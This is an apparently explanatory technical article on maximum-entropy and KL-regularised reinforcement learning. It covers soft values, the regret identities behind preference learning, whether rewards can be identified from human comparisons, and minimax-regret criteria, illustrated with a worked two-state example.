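# Reward and regret formulations of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and whether the reward can be identified

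## What do reward, regret, maximum entropy and identifiability mean here?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for sequential decisions. An agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Over many rounds, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus to the reward for randomness in the agent's choices.

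Textbook treatments take the reward as given, but engineers often have to infer it from people, because nobody can write down a formula for good driving or a helpful answer. In inverse reinforcement learning, they watch an expert and look for a reward that would explain the expert's actions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they usually show people two short stretches of behaviour and ask which is better. Both methods need an assumption about what human judgements measure, which may be the reward that the behaviour collected or its regret, the shortfall from the best behaviour available. The difference matters for a learner that has to infer the reward. An agent that already knows the reward can use either measure, because the best attainable total is a fixed number and measuring the distance to it doesn't change how policies rank.

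Whether the reward can be identified matters because a system trained on human judgements is limited by the information they contain. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions will often fit the same data equally well, and that more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. This is harmless if they all lead to the same behaviour. Otherwise, which one the algorithm learns depends on factors unrelated to what people wanted, such as the starting values of a neural network. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, list financial loss and human injury among the possible consequences of a poorly aligned reward.

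### The maximum-entropy objective

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) for the next state s', a reward function r(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes action a in state s.

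An ordinary agent maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. A maximum-entropy agent maximises

J(π) = E_π Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t,a_t) + α H(π(·|s_t)) ), where H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s).

The entropy H is zero for a policy that always picks the same action. It reaches its maximum, log |A| for |A| actions, when all actions are equally likely. The temperature α sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. At α = 1, one unit of entropy (a nat, since the logarithm is natural) counts as much as one unit of reward. As α shrinks towards zero, the agent approaches the ordinary reward-maximiser, and as α grows, the reward matters less.

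The usual engineering reasons for the entropy bonus are easier optimisation and better exploration (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). The bonus also helps anyone who wants to infer a reward from behaviour. A pure reward-maximiser's behaviour shows little more than which action is best in each state, whereas a maximum-entropy agent takes every action some of the time, with frequencies that reflect how good each action is.

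The KL-regularised objective swaps the entropy bonus for a penalty on departing from a fixed reference policy π_ref:

J_KL(π) = E_π Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t,a_t) − α KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π_ref(·|s_t)) ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ_a p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), is zero when p and q agree and grows as p puts more weight on actions to which q gives little. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, list recommender systems and the fine-tuning of language models among its uses. In fine-tuning, the reference policy π_ref is normally the model before preference training. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) observe in *Contrastive Preference Learning* that the maximum-entropy and KL-regularised objectives differ only by a term in the reward. A maximum-entropy agent with reward r + α log π_ref is a KL-regularised agent with reward r.

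The KL divergence from a uniform reference policy equals log |A| − H, so penalizing it is equivalent to adding the plain entropy bonus if every policy makes the same number of decisions, as in Murphy's fixed-horizon derivation. If episodes can end early, the KL penalty also subtracts α log |A| for each further decision, which gives the agent a reason to stop.

### Soft values and the softmax policy

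The soft value V^π(s) is the expected discounted total from state s onwards under policy π, entropy bonuses included. The soft Q-value Q^π(s,a) is the same total once the agent has already chosen a, so it omits the bonus for the choice at s itself. "Hard" values leave entropy out altogether. With a finite set of actions, the relations that Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, start from are

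V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) ( Q^π(s,a) − α log π(a|s) ),

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V^π(s')].

For the best policy, the first line becomes a small optimisation problem at each state: choose the action probabilities that make the sum as large as possible. Murphy solves it with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which forces the probabilities to add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero gives

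Q*(s,a) − α(1 + log π(a|s)) − λ = 0.

So log π(a|s) equals Q*(s,a)/α plus a term that is the same for every action, and the probabilities are proportional to exp(Q*(s,a)/α). Normalising them and substituting them back yields the soft Bellman equations and the optimal policy:

V*(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q*(s,a)/α),

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V*(s')],

π*(a|s) = exp( (Q*(s,a) − V*(s))/α ).

Hejna et al. and Cho et al. both attribute this form of the policy to Brian Ziebart's 2010 work. Taking logarithms gives A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s), where A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) is the optimal advantage, which measures how an action compares with optimal behaviour from the same state. If α is known, the policy's probabilities therefore determine the advantages, and vice versa. For the KL-regularised objective, the same steps give V*(s) = α log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q*(s,a)/α), and π_ref(a|s) multiplies the exponential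 in the policy.

The log-sum-exp in the first equation is a smoothed maximum, at least as large as the largest Q-value and at most α log |A| above it. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, sets α = 1 and proves that the equations have exactly one solution when γ < 1. Changing every Q-value by at most ε changes the log-sum-exp by at most ε, and multiplying by the discount factor reduces that bound to γε. Applying the equations repeatedly therefore leads from any starting guess to the same solution. Each reward yields one maximum-entropy policy, whereas hard optimal policies can tie, so papers that use hard values refer to a set of optimal policies.

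Economists derived the same equations using dynamic discrete choice models. At each step, the agent in such a model adds a private random shock to the value of every action and takes the action with the highest total, without randomising. Kang proves that if the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale 1 and mean zero, the agent chooses each action with exactly the same probability as a maximum-entropy agent with α = 1. An observer who sees only states and actions cannot tell whether an agent is randomising deliberately or responding to private shocks. Econometric results on recovering preferences from choices therefore also apply to maximum-entropy agents.

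### A two-step example

A problem with two states illustrates these quantities. The agent starts at s0, where action L gives a reward of 0 and leads to s1, while action R gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. At s1, L gives a reward of 2 and R gives 0, and both end the episode. Only the agent's choices are random, and γ = α = 1. Discounting is unnecessary because an episode contains at most two decisions. The value after an episode ends is zero.

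The solution runs backwards from s1, where the Q-values are simply the rewards:

V*(s1) = log(e² + e⁰) = 2.127, and π*(L|s1) = exp(2 − 2.127) = 0.881.

At s0, action L pays nothing now but leads to a state worth 2.127, and R pays 1:

V*(s0) = log(e^2.127 + e¹) = 2.408, and π*(L|s0) = exp(2.127 − 2.408) = 0.755.

| State | Action | Reward | Q* | Probability under π* | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
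| s0 | L | 0 | 2.127 | 0.755 | −0.281 |
| s0 | R | 1 | 1.000 | 0.245 | −1.408 |
| s1 | L | 2 | 2.000 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| s1 | R | 0 | 0.000 | 0.119 | −2.127 |

A policy that maximises reward alone would play L twice and collect 2. The maximum-entropy policy collects about 1.58 on average, and its entropy adds 0.83, for a total of 2.41. Under this objective, flipping a fair coin at each state scores 2.04, slightly more than the 2 from always playing L.

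Small changes in the assumed model of the agent alter these numbers. Skalse and colleagues distinguish the maximum-entropy policy from the "Boltzmann-rational" one, which applies the same softmax to hard values. The hard value of s1 is 2, so the Boltzmann-rational agent plays L at s0 with probability 0.731, compared with 0.755 for the maximum-entropy agent. A KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy lowers this probability to 0.607, because L leads to a second decision and the penalty subtracts log 2 = 0.693 from that decision's value. An analyst who observes the agent's choices but assumes the wrong one of these models will infer a somewhat different reward.

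### What regret compares

In online learning, regret is measured over the whole learning process. Murphy defines it as the gap between the optimal policy's expected return and the learner's. For a learner that follows policies π_1, …, π_T over T episodes, the cumulative regret is Σ_t ( V*(s0) − V^{π_t}(s0) ). Researchers usually ask how fast this sum grows with T. If it grows in proportion to T, the learner keeps making mistakes at the same rate.

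Regret depends on whether it is calculated from soft or hard values. Ji and colleagues study the simplest case, a bandit problem with a single state, K actions and unknown average rewards between 0 and 1, and they measure regret against the KL-regularised objective. Writing η for 1/α, they show that with a weak penalty (η above √(T/K)) their algorithm's regret over T rounds grows roughly as √(KT), as it does without any penalty. With a stronger penalty, the bound is of order ηK log² T, which grows far more slowly in T. They warn that such an algorithm may still have high ordinary regret. In the two-step example, for instance, an agent that plays π* from the first episode has no regularised regret, but it falls about 0.42 short of the best attainable reward in every episode, or about 42 over a hundred episodes.

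Writers on human preferences use "regret" more locally, for a score of one action in one state. Knox and colleagues define it as −A*(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a) and add it up over the segment, the short stretch of states and actions that a person sees. This optimal-advantage regret is the expected return lost by taking the action if everything after it is optimal. Because Q* averages over chance outcomes, a bad decision that happens to turn out well still has high regret. Knox and colleagues use hard values, so an optimal action has zero regret. In the example, R has a regret of 1 at s0 and 2 at s1, and L has zero regret at both. With soft values, every action has positive regret, because −A* = −α log π* and every action has a probability below 1. Even the best action at s0 has a regret of 0.281.

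Cho and colleagues object that optimal-advantage regret ignores which policy was acting. They define regret as V*(s) − Q^μ(s,a), where μ is the behaviour policy, which produced the data and keeps acting after a. If μ always plays R at s1, then choosing L at s0 earns nothing, so Q^μ(s0,L) = 0 and the behaviour-policy regret of L is 2.408. Choosing R at s0 ends the episode, so its regret is 1.408 regardless of how μ acts at s1. Optimal-advantage regret reverses the order, with 0.281 for L and 1.408 for R, so two people can both use "regret" correctly and disagree about which action was the mistake.

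Cho and colleagues criticise Hejna and colleagues for treating negated regret and the optimal advantage as the same thing. The criticism is right as a matter of definition, since the two are equal for every action only if the continuation is optimal. Behaviour-policy regret is also closer to the older usage, because with hard values, averaging it over the first action of μ gives V*(s0) − V^μ(s0), which is what one episode adds to cumulative regret. But computing it requires knowing which policy produced each segment. Whether people have either quantity in mind when they compare segments is an empirical question.

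### What "identifiable" promises

Learning from comparisons also requires a model of how people choose. The logistic model, or Bradley–Terry model, gives each option a score and sets the probability that a person prefers option 1 to option 2 at 1/(1 + exp(−(score 1 − score 2))). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If option 1 leads by one point, it is about 73%, and it approaches 100% as the lead grows. The score of a segment may be its partial return (the sum of the rewards inside it) or its negated regret.

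Identifiability concerns what unlimited data would determine, given a model of the person who demonstrates or judges. This definition leaves out sample size, estimation noise and weak optimisers, so more data of the same kind cannot overturn a negative result, and a positive result does not guarantee success in practice. Authors differ on what the data must determine.

In the strictest sense, a reward is identifiable if the data determine it uniquely or up to an additive constant. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) use this sense in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They show that, with entropy regularisation, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant from demonstrations under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. One environment and one discount factor are generally not enough, because distinct rewards can produce the same softmax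 policy, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also notes. In the example, subtracting 1 from the reward for L at s0 and adding 1 to both rewards at s1 leaves all four action probabilities unchanged.

Knox and colleagues use a weaker definition of identifiability. They imagine a dataset in which every possible pair of segments of a given length appears infinitely often, with labels drawn from the preference model. The model is identifiable if every combination of reward function and discount factor that best fits these data has the same set of optimal policies as the true combination. This policy-level identifiability is enough for someone who only wants an optimal policy in that environment.

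This standard is still coarse because it uses hard optimal policies, which are defined without the entropy term. Suppose the reward for L at s1 were 3 instead of 2. Playing L twice would remain the only optimal policy, so the two rewards are equivalent by the criterion of Knox and colleagues. The maximum-entropy policy does change: the probability of L rises from 0.881 to 0.953 at s1 and from 0.755 to 0.886 at s0. The two rewards can also lead to different optimal policies if the environment changes. If the designers raised the reward for R at s0 to 2.5, the agent with the original reward at s1 should choose R at s0, while the agent with the altered reward should still choose L.

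Some papers use "identifiable" in other senses. Hejna and colleagues use it to mean that the training objective can reach a loss of zero. Taken literally, this can't happen with noisy labels, because the cross-entropy loss then has a minimum above zero. The charitable reading is that the model can match the preference probabilities perfectly, but this doesn't establish how many rewards fit equally well. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) starts from the exact sense, finds it unattainable in many games, and instead seeks a reward that approximately preserves the players' strategic behaviour.

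Skalse and colleagues offer a test that covers all these cases. They treat the data source as a function f that maps a reward R to the data it would generate, and the intended use as a function g that maps R to whatever the user needs, such as an optimal policy. The data suffice if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), that is, if any two rewards that generate the same data also give the user the same result. In the two-step example, data that revealed only the hard optimal policy would suffice for an engineer who wants a reward-maximiser in that environment, but not for one who plans to train with an entropy bonus, because the data cannot distinguish a reward of 2 from a reward of 3.

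## How is maximising an entropy-regularised reward the same as minimising regret?

For a fixed reward, the policy with the highest value V^π(s) also has the lowest regret, V*(s) − V^π(s), because V*(s) does not depend on π. This is true for any objective, but with entropy regularisation the regret also equals α times the KL divergence of the policy from the optimal one, accumulated over the states that the policy visits. This formula has no reward term, which makes it attractive to researchers who want to learn a policy from human judgements without estimating a reward first.

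### Log-probabilities as advantages

The formula uses the identity A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s), which comes from taking the logarithm of the softmax policy. Since probabilities sum to 1, the exponentials of A*/α must also sum to 1 over actions, a constraint that most tables of numbers don't satisfy. Hejna and colleagues note that enforcing this constraint on a learned advantage function is intractable for large networks in continuous spaces, whereas a policy satisfies it automatically. They also show that any advantage function computed from a policy in this way is optimal for some reward. One such reward is r(s,a) = α log π(a|s), because the soft Bellman equations then hold with V* = 0 everywhere.

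### Unrolling the regret

An agent that chooses according to π(·|s) now and behaves optimally afterwards obtains Σ_a π(a|s)(Q*(s,a) − α log π(a|s)). Substituting Q* = V* + α log π* gives

Σ_a π(a|s)( Q*(s,a) − α log π(a|s) ) = V*(s) − α KL(π(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s)).

The last term is the cost of deviating from π* at a single state. The value of π itself is V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s)(Q^π(s,a) − α log π(a|s)). Subtracting this from V*(s) cancels the log π terms and leaves

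V*(s) − V^π(s) = α KL(π(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s)) + Σ_a π(a|s)( Q*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) ).

Q* and Q^π contain the same immediate reward, so their difference is γ E[V*(s') − V^π(s')], the discounted regret from the next state onwards. That regret obeys the same equation. Substituting it repeatedly for T steps leaves a remainder of γ^T times the expected regret at step T, which vanishes as T grows because values are bounded and γ < 1. The result is

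V*(s) − V^π(s) = α E_π Σ_{t≥0} γ^t KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π*(·|s_t)), with s_0 = s.

The right-hand side is α times the sequential KL divergence with the current state included. Researchers in optimisation call this result "soft sub-optimality" and usually cite *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), by Mei and colleagues. *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (2022) reproduces the proof, and *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) lists the formula among standard results. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Tran, Wan and colleagues prove it for α = 1 in a slightly different way, by solving the soft Bellman equation for the reward and summing along a trajectory so that the V* terms telescope.

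In the two-step example, an agent that flips a fair coin at both states scores 2.040 against the optimal 2.408, so its regret is 0.368. The KL divergence of the coin flip from π* is 0.151 at s0 and 0.434 at s1. The agent reaches s1 half the time, so its expected total divergence is 0.151 + 0.5 × 0.434 = 0.368, which equals its regret. An agent that always plays L has slightly more regret, −log 0.755 − log 0.881 = 0.408. With hard values the order reverses, and the agent that always plays L has a regret of 0 while the coin-flipping agent has a regret of 1.

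A more general formula explains why the regret contains nothing but KL terms. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) compares any two policies by a "soft performance difference", which in the present notation is

V^π(s) − V^π′(s) = E_π Σ_t γ^t [ Q^π′(s_t,a_t) − α log π′(a_t|s_t) − V^π′(s_t) − α KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π′(·|s_t)) ].

If π′ is the optimal policy, the first three terms in the bracket sum to zero for every action because A* = α log π*, but for any other π′ they generally do not.

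A learning algorithm usually doesn't have π*, so it cannot evaluate the KL divergence directly. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) extends the identity to general state and action spaces, with signs reversed because it minimises costs, and also gives an upper bound on the regret. The bound replaces π* inside the KL divergence with the softmax of the current policy's Q-values, and takes the expectation over the states that the optimal policy visits. For the coin-flipper, the softmax of its Q-values gives L probability 2/3 at s0 and 0.881 at s1. The bound is 0.387, close to the true regret of 0.368.

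The expectation in the exact identity is over the states that π visits, so deviations at other states do not add to the regret. An agent that always plays R at s0 has a regret of 1.408 whatever its policy at s1. Tran and colleagues estimate rewards from demonstrations, plan with those rewards in a new environment, and bound the error in each policy's estimated value. The chosen policy's regret is then at most its own error bound plus that of the optimal policy. They use the identity to convert this into a limit on how far the chosen policy's behaviour can differ from optimal behaviour at the states it reaches.

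### Which optimum the two objectives share

When there are several possible rewards, the policy that maximises average value also minimises average regret, provided that the transition probabilities and the averaging weights stay fixed. Average regret is the average of V*_r minus the average of V^π_r, and only the second average depends on π. Expected return is linear in the reward and the entropy bonus is the same under each reward, so this policy is the maximum-entropy policy for the average reward.

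The lowest average regret can be above zero. Suppose the reward for L at s1 is either 3 or 1, with equal probability, and the agent never learns which. The average is 2, so the best policy still chooses L with probability 0.881 at s1. Starting from s1, its regret is 0.041 if the reward is 3 and 0.067 if it is 1, or 0.054 on average. This is the lowest average regret any policy can achieve, and it is above zero because no policy is optimal for both rewards.

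The argument fails when the optimiser can also change the reward, because V*_r depends on the reward and is no longer a constant that drops out. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm like the one in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* revises its reward estimate at every iteration, and the regret identity holds separately for each estimate, with a different optimal policy each time. Minimising the worst regret over several rewards is also a different problem from maximising the worst value.

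### The regret of a single action

Human judgements usually concern particular actions, so preference learning needs the regret of one action in one state. Cho and colleagues supply it through what they call the Policy Deviation Theorem. For any behaviour policy μ,

For a policy μ and the optimal policy π*, the entropy-regularised action values satisfy Q*(s,a) − Q^μ(s,a) = α D(μ ‖ π*; s,a), where α > 0 is the entropy weight. Here D(μ ‖ π*; s,a) = E_μ Σ_{t≥1} γ^t KL(μ(·|s_t) ‖ π*(·|s_t)), with s_0 = s and a_0 = a, is the expected discounted sum of KL divergences from μ to π* at the states μ visits after the first action. Since Q* doesn't depend on μ, maximising Q^μ(s,a) is the same as minimising D(μ ‖ π*; s,a).

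The sum starts at t = 1 because a has already been chosen. Cho and colleagues prove the theorem by defining an operator that maps one candidate for Q^μ to another, showing that it has a single fixed point, and checking that Q* − α D is that point. The regret identity gives a one-line proof. The immediate rewards cancel in Q* − Q^μ, which leaves γ E[V*(s') − V^μ(s')], and the identity applies from s' onwards. They compare their theorem, which allows random transitions, with earlier results for language models, which cover only single-step problems or deterministic transitions.

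Adding V* − Q* = −α log π* gives the behaviour-policy regret

V*(s) − Q^μ(s,a) = −α log π*(a|s) + α D(μ ‖ π*; s,a).

The log term is the optimal-advantage regret, and the divergence adds the regret from what μ does next. In the example, suppose μ chooses uniformly at s1. The value of s1 under μ is then 1 + log 2 = 1.693, which is 2.127 − 1.693 = 0.434 below optimal and equals the KL divergence of μ from π* there. The regret of L at s0 is 0.281 + 0.434, or about 0.71. If μ always plays R at s1, the divergence rises to 2.127, and the regret of L at s0 is 0.281 + 2.127 = 2.408, as given earlier. L has less regret than R at s0 only if μ plays L at s1 more than about 23% of the time.

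The average of these action regrets over μ differs from the policy's regret by the entropy bonus for the choice at that state, which V^μ includes and Q^μ leaves out. For the coin-flipper at s0, the average is (0.714 + 1.408)/2 = 1.061 and the policy's regret is 0.368. The difference is the entropy bonus at s0, log 2.

Over a complete episode with deterministic transitions and no discounting, optimal-advantage regrets sum to V*(s0) minus the reward collected. For an agent that plays L twice, that is 0.281 + 0.127 = 2.408 − 2. Summing behaviour-policy regrets counts some deviations more than once. In an episode with three decisions, for example, the expected deviation at the third state enters the regret of both earlier actions. The sum is still a valid score for comparing segments, but it does not equal the value lost over the segment.

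### With a reference policy

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, prove the corresponding results for the KL-regularised objective. The log-probability becomes a log-ratio, A*(s,a) = α log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)), and the deviation theorem keeps its form, so that

V*(s) − Q^μ(s,a) = −α log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) + α D(μ ‖ π*; s,a).

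Both formulas follow from the plain ones by substituting r + α log π_ref for the reward. The substitution leaves the values V unchanged and adds α log π_ref(a|s) to every Q-value. This term cancels in Q* − Q^μ.

The log-ratio allows an action to have negative regret. With a uniform reference policy, V*(s1) falls to 2.127 − 0.693 = 1.434, while L at s1 still has a Q-value of 2, so its regret is −0.566. This happens because V* includes the penalty for the choice at s1 and Q* does not. An action's optimal-advantage regret is negative whenever the optimal policy gives the action more probability than the reference policy does. Kim and colleagues describe regret as suboptimality relative to the best available decision, but that description fits hard values, where the minimum regret is zero. The regret of a whole policy is still non-negative, because it is a sum of KL divergences.

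### Cho and colleagues' corollary

Cho and colleagues also state a corollary that appears to answer the question in the heading directly. They claim that maximising the maximum-entropy objective with negative regret as the reward is equivalent to minimising the sequential KL divergence between the learned policy and the behaviour policy. Write π_ψ for the learned policy and μ for the policy that produced a preferred segment. The quantity that they maximise is the average, over preferred state–action pairs (s,a) in the dataset, of

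−Reg(s,a) − α log π_ψ(a|s), where −Reg(s,a) = α log π_ψ(a|s) − α D(μ ‖ π_ψ; s,a).

The two log terms cancel, leaving −α D(μ ‖ π_ψ; s,a), so the algebra is correct. Calling the left-hand side a maximum-entropy objective is harder to defend. In such an objective, the agent's own policy generates the actions, and averaging −log π(a|s) over them gives the policy's entropy. Here the actions come from the dataset, so averaging −log π_ψ(a|s) over them rewards the learner for giving low probability to the actions that people preferred. This exactly offsets the part of the regret that would have raised that probability.

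The "reward" also changes with the policy, because the learned policy π_ψ replaces π* in the regret formula. V* is therefore no longer a constant, and the argument for a shared optimum does not apply. Because of this switch, the policy being trained is the second argument of KL(μ ‖ π_ψ), so Cho and colleagues call it a forward divergence. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy being trained is the first argument of KL(π ‖ π*), which most authors call a reverse divergence.

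The remaining result is about imitation, and it is limited. Because the sum in D starts at t = 1, the objective does not depend on the learned policy's choice at the state where a person preferred an action, unless μ returns to that state later or reaches it from another pair in the data. With only one decision per episode, D is zero for every policy, so the objective is the same for all policies. In the two-step example, suppose the only preferred pair is L at s0, from an agent that then chooses L or R with equal probability at s1. The objective is optimal when the learner does the same at s1, even though L gives a reward of 2 there and R gives 0. The learner's behaviour at s0 does not affect the objective, so always playing R there is as good as any other choice.

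Cho and colleagues say in their proof that the minimum requires the learned policy to match the behaviour policy on each preferred pair. The formula doesn't support this, because the current choice no longer appears in it. When several behaviour policies reach the same later state, no single policy can match them all, and the minimiser is their average, weighted by how often each one reaches that state. The paper's discussion more accurately describes the process as an aggregation of the policies behind the preferred segments. The corollary does not undermine the training loss, which keeps the log term and also uses the rejected segments.

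A correct version of the claim holds the reward fixed and lets the learned policy generate the actions. Take the negated optimal-advantage regret, A* = α log π*, as the reward. The maximum-entropy objective is then

E_π Σ_t γ^t ( α log π*(a_t|s_t) − α log π(a_t|s_t) ) = −α E_π Σ_t γ^t KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π*(·|s_t)),

and its maximum is π*. Behaviour-policy regret does not work in this role. With μ uniform at s1, the rewards at s0 become −0.714 for L and −1.408 for R, and the best policy plays L with probability 2/3 instead of 0.755. The reward has charged L for mistakes at s1 that the new agent will not repeat.

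### What the identities assume

All these formulas require π* to be exactly optimal for the entropy-regularised objective. If π* is replaced by a good but suboptimal policy, the extra terms in the soft performance difference return, and the KL divergence no longer measures the shortfall. Hejna and colleagues show that a learner can always treat its current policy as optimal for some reward, but it is a separate assumption that a person has that reward in mind.

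The temperature must also be known. L is 7.4 times as likely as R at s1, which is consistent with either a reward gap of 2 at α = 1 or a gap of 4 at α = 2. The discount factor doesn't appear in A* = α log π*, but it sets the weight of later deviations in D. Computing D also requires the transition probabilities, or sample trajectories from μ.

Finally, π* must give every action positive probability, or the logarithm is infinite. Tran and colleagues show that it does when rewards are finite, there are finitely many actions and γ < 1. Under a KL penalty, π_ref must also give every action positive probability. An action with zero probability under π_ref has zero probability under π*, so any policy that uses it has infinite regret.

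### Where soft and hard regret part

Suppose a state offers n equally good actions. The optimal policy chooses each with probability 1/n, so each has a hard regret of zero but a soft regret of α log n. At α = 1, that is 0.69 for two actions and 6.9 for a thousand. A segment that passes through states with many good actions therefore scores worse than one through states with a single good action, even if every action in both is optimal. Listing the same action twice under different names would also raise the soft regret. A uniform reference policy removes this artefact because it also gives each action probability 1/n, so the log of the ratio between the two policies is zero.

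With continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, π*(a|s) is a probability density and can exceed 1. If the optimal policy is uniform over an interval of width 0.1, its density there is 10 and the soft regret of each action in the interval is −2.3α. The regret of an action also depends on the units. Expressing a one-dimensional action in centimetres instead of metres divides the density by 100 and adds 4.6α to the regret of every action. This doesn't affect comparisons between segments of equal length, because both sides gain the same amount. It doesn't affect KL divergences either, since they compare two densities in the same units, so the regret of a policy stays non-negative. But the regret of a policy can be infinite, because a policy that always applies exactly the same torque has an infinite KL divergence from any smooth density.

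As α shrinks, soft regret approaches hard regret if the set of actions is finite. The example shows how quickly.

| α | L at s0 | R at s0 | L at s1 | R at s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.281 | 1.408 | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 0.5 | 0.062 | 1.071 | 0.009 | 2.009 |
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | 1.000 | below 0.001 | 2.000 |
| Hard regret | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The KL divergence of a suboptimal policy from π* grows without limit as α falls to 0, but α times the divergence stays finite. At α = 0, A* = α log π* becomes zero times minus infinity for suboptimal actions, which is undefined. We can then tell from the policy which actions are bad, but not how bad they are. This information becomes hard to extract in practice well before α reaches 0. At α = 0.1, the optimal policy plays R at s1 about once in 485 million choices.

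Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, study the KL-regularised objective as α → 0. If there are finitely many states and actions, and at least one hard optimal policy has a finite accumulated KL divergence from the reference, the regularised optimal policies converge to the hard optimal policy with the smallest such divergence.

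With continuous actions, the link to hard regret can fail because the regularised optimum may not approach the hard optimum as the temperature α goes to zero. Jhaveri and colleagues consider a single state with actions between 0 and 1, a uniform reference policy, and a reward of 1 for the action 1/2 and 0 for all others. The hard optimum is 1, but the regularised optimum is 0 at every temperature because the reference policy gives any single action zero probability. If the optimal Q-function is continuous in the action, the values agree in the limit, but the policies may still not converge. The error in the Q-values can shrink in proportion to α, and the softmax divides that error by α, so its effect on the policy may not vanish.

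Their remedy is to compute the Q-values at a temperature that shrinks faster than the one used for choosing actions. The policy then converges to the reference policy restricted to optimal actions, which can differ from the ordinary limit. Suppose action R ends an episode with a reward of 1, while action L leads to a second choice between rewards of 1 and 0. Both L and R are optimal. With a uniform reference policy and no discounting, the ordinary limiting policy chooses L only a third of the time, because the second choice adds a further KL penalty. With separate temperatures, the limiting policy chooses L half the time.

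## Which unknown-goal and adversarial problems does a maximum-entropy policy solve?

Maximising average reward and minimising average regret over several possible rewards select the same policy, but maximising worst-case reward and minimising worst-case regret can select different ones. Suppose an agent chooses once between actions A and B without knowing whether it is in the rich case, where A gives a reward of 10 and B gives 6, or the poor case, where A gives 0 and B gives 1. If it picks A with probability x, its expected reward is 6 + 4x in the rich case and 1 − x in the poor one. The reward is always lower in the poor case, so the agent maximises its worst-case reward by picking B (x = 0). Its regret is 4(1 − x) in the rich case and x in the poor one, so picking B gives a regret of 4 in the rich case. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when they are equal, so an agent that minimises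 worst-case regret picks A with probability 0.8 and has a regret of 0.8 in either case.

The two criteria differ because the best attainable reward is 10 in the rich case and 1 in the poor one. Regret subtracts each maximum from the rewards in its case, which turns (10, 6) into (0, −4) and (0, 1) into (−1, 0). Maximising the worst-case reward with these shifted numbers gives x = 0.8. So adding a constant to all the rewards in one case, which doesn't change the best action there, can change the policy with the best worst-case reward but never the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

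*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) attributes the minimax-regret criterion to Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) describes its appeal as robustness without too much conservatism. However, finding the minimax-regret policy is intractable in general, as *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Kim, 2012) notes. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses the same criterion with deterministic policies. In the example, the best deterministic choice is A, with a worst-case regret of 1 instead of 0.8.

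Maximum-entropy policies also randomise, but whether they solve unknown-goal and adversarial problems depends on how the goal varies and which reward the agent receives.

### Repeating an episode until it succeeds

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, consider an agent that has to reproduce a target trajectory, a complete sequence of states and actions, without knowing which trajectory is the target. The target τ* is drawn once from a known distribution p, and the agent repeats the episode until it produces τ*. They compare the agent to a physician who tries one treatment after another until the patient recovers.

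A policy that produces τ* with probability π(τ*) needs 1/π(τ*) episodes on average, so they define the regret as

Regret(π) = E_{τ*~p}[ 1/π(τ*) ] = Σ_τ p(τ)/π(τ).

Strictly, only failed episodes incur regret, which lowers the total by 1 but doesn't change the best policy. Subject to the probabilities summing to 1, the sum is smallest when the derivative −p(τ)/π(τ)² is the same for every trajectory. This gives the square-root rule, in which π(τ) is proportional to √p(τ), and the lowest possible regret is (Σ_τ √p(τ))².

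If an episode has only one decision, a reward of ½ log p produces exactly this rule at α = 1, because the softmax policy is proportional to exp(½ log p) = √p. With two options and p = (0.64, 0.36), the policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Probability of each option | Expected episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root rule | 4/7, 3/7 | 1.96 |
| Matching p | 0.64, 0.36 | 2 |
| Uniform | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 |
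| Always the first option | 1, 0 | infinite |

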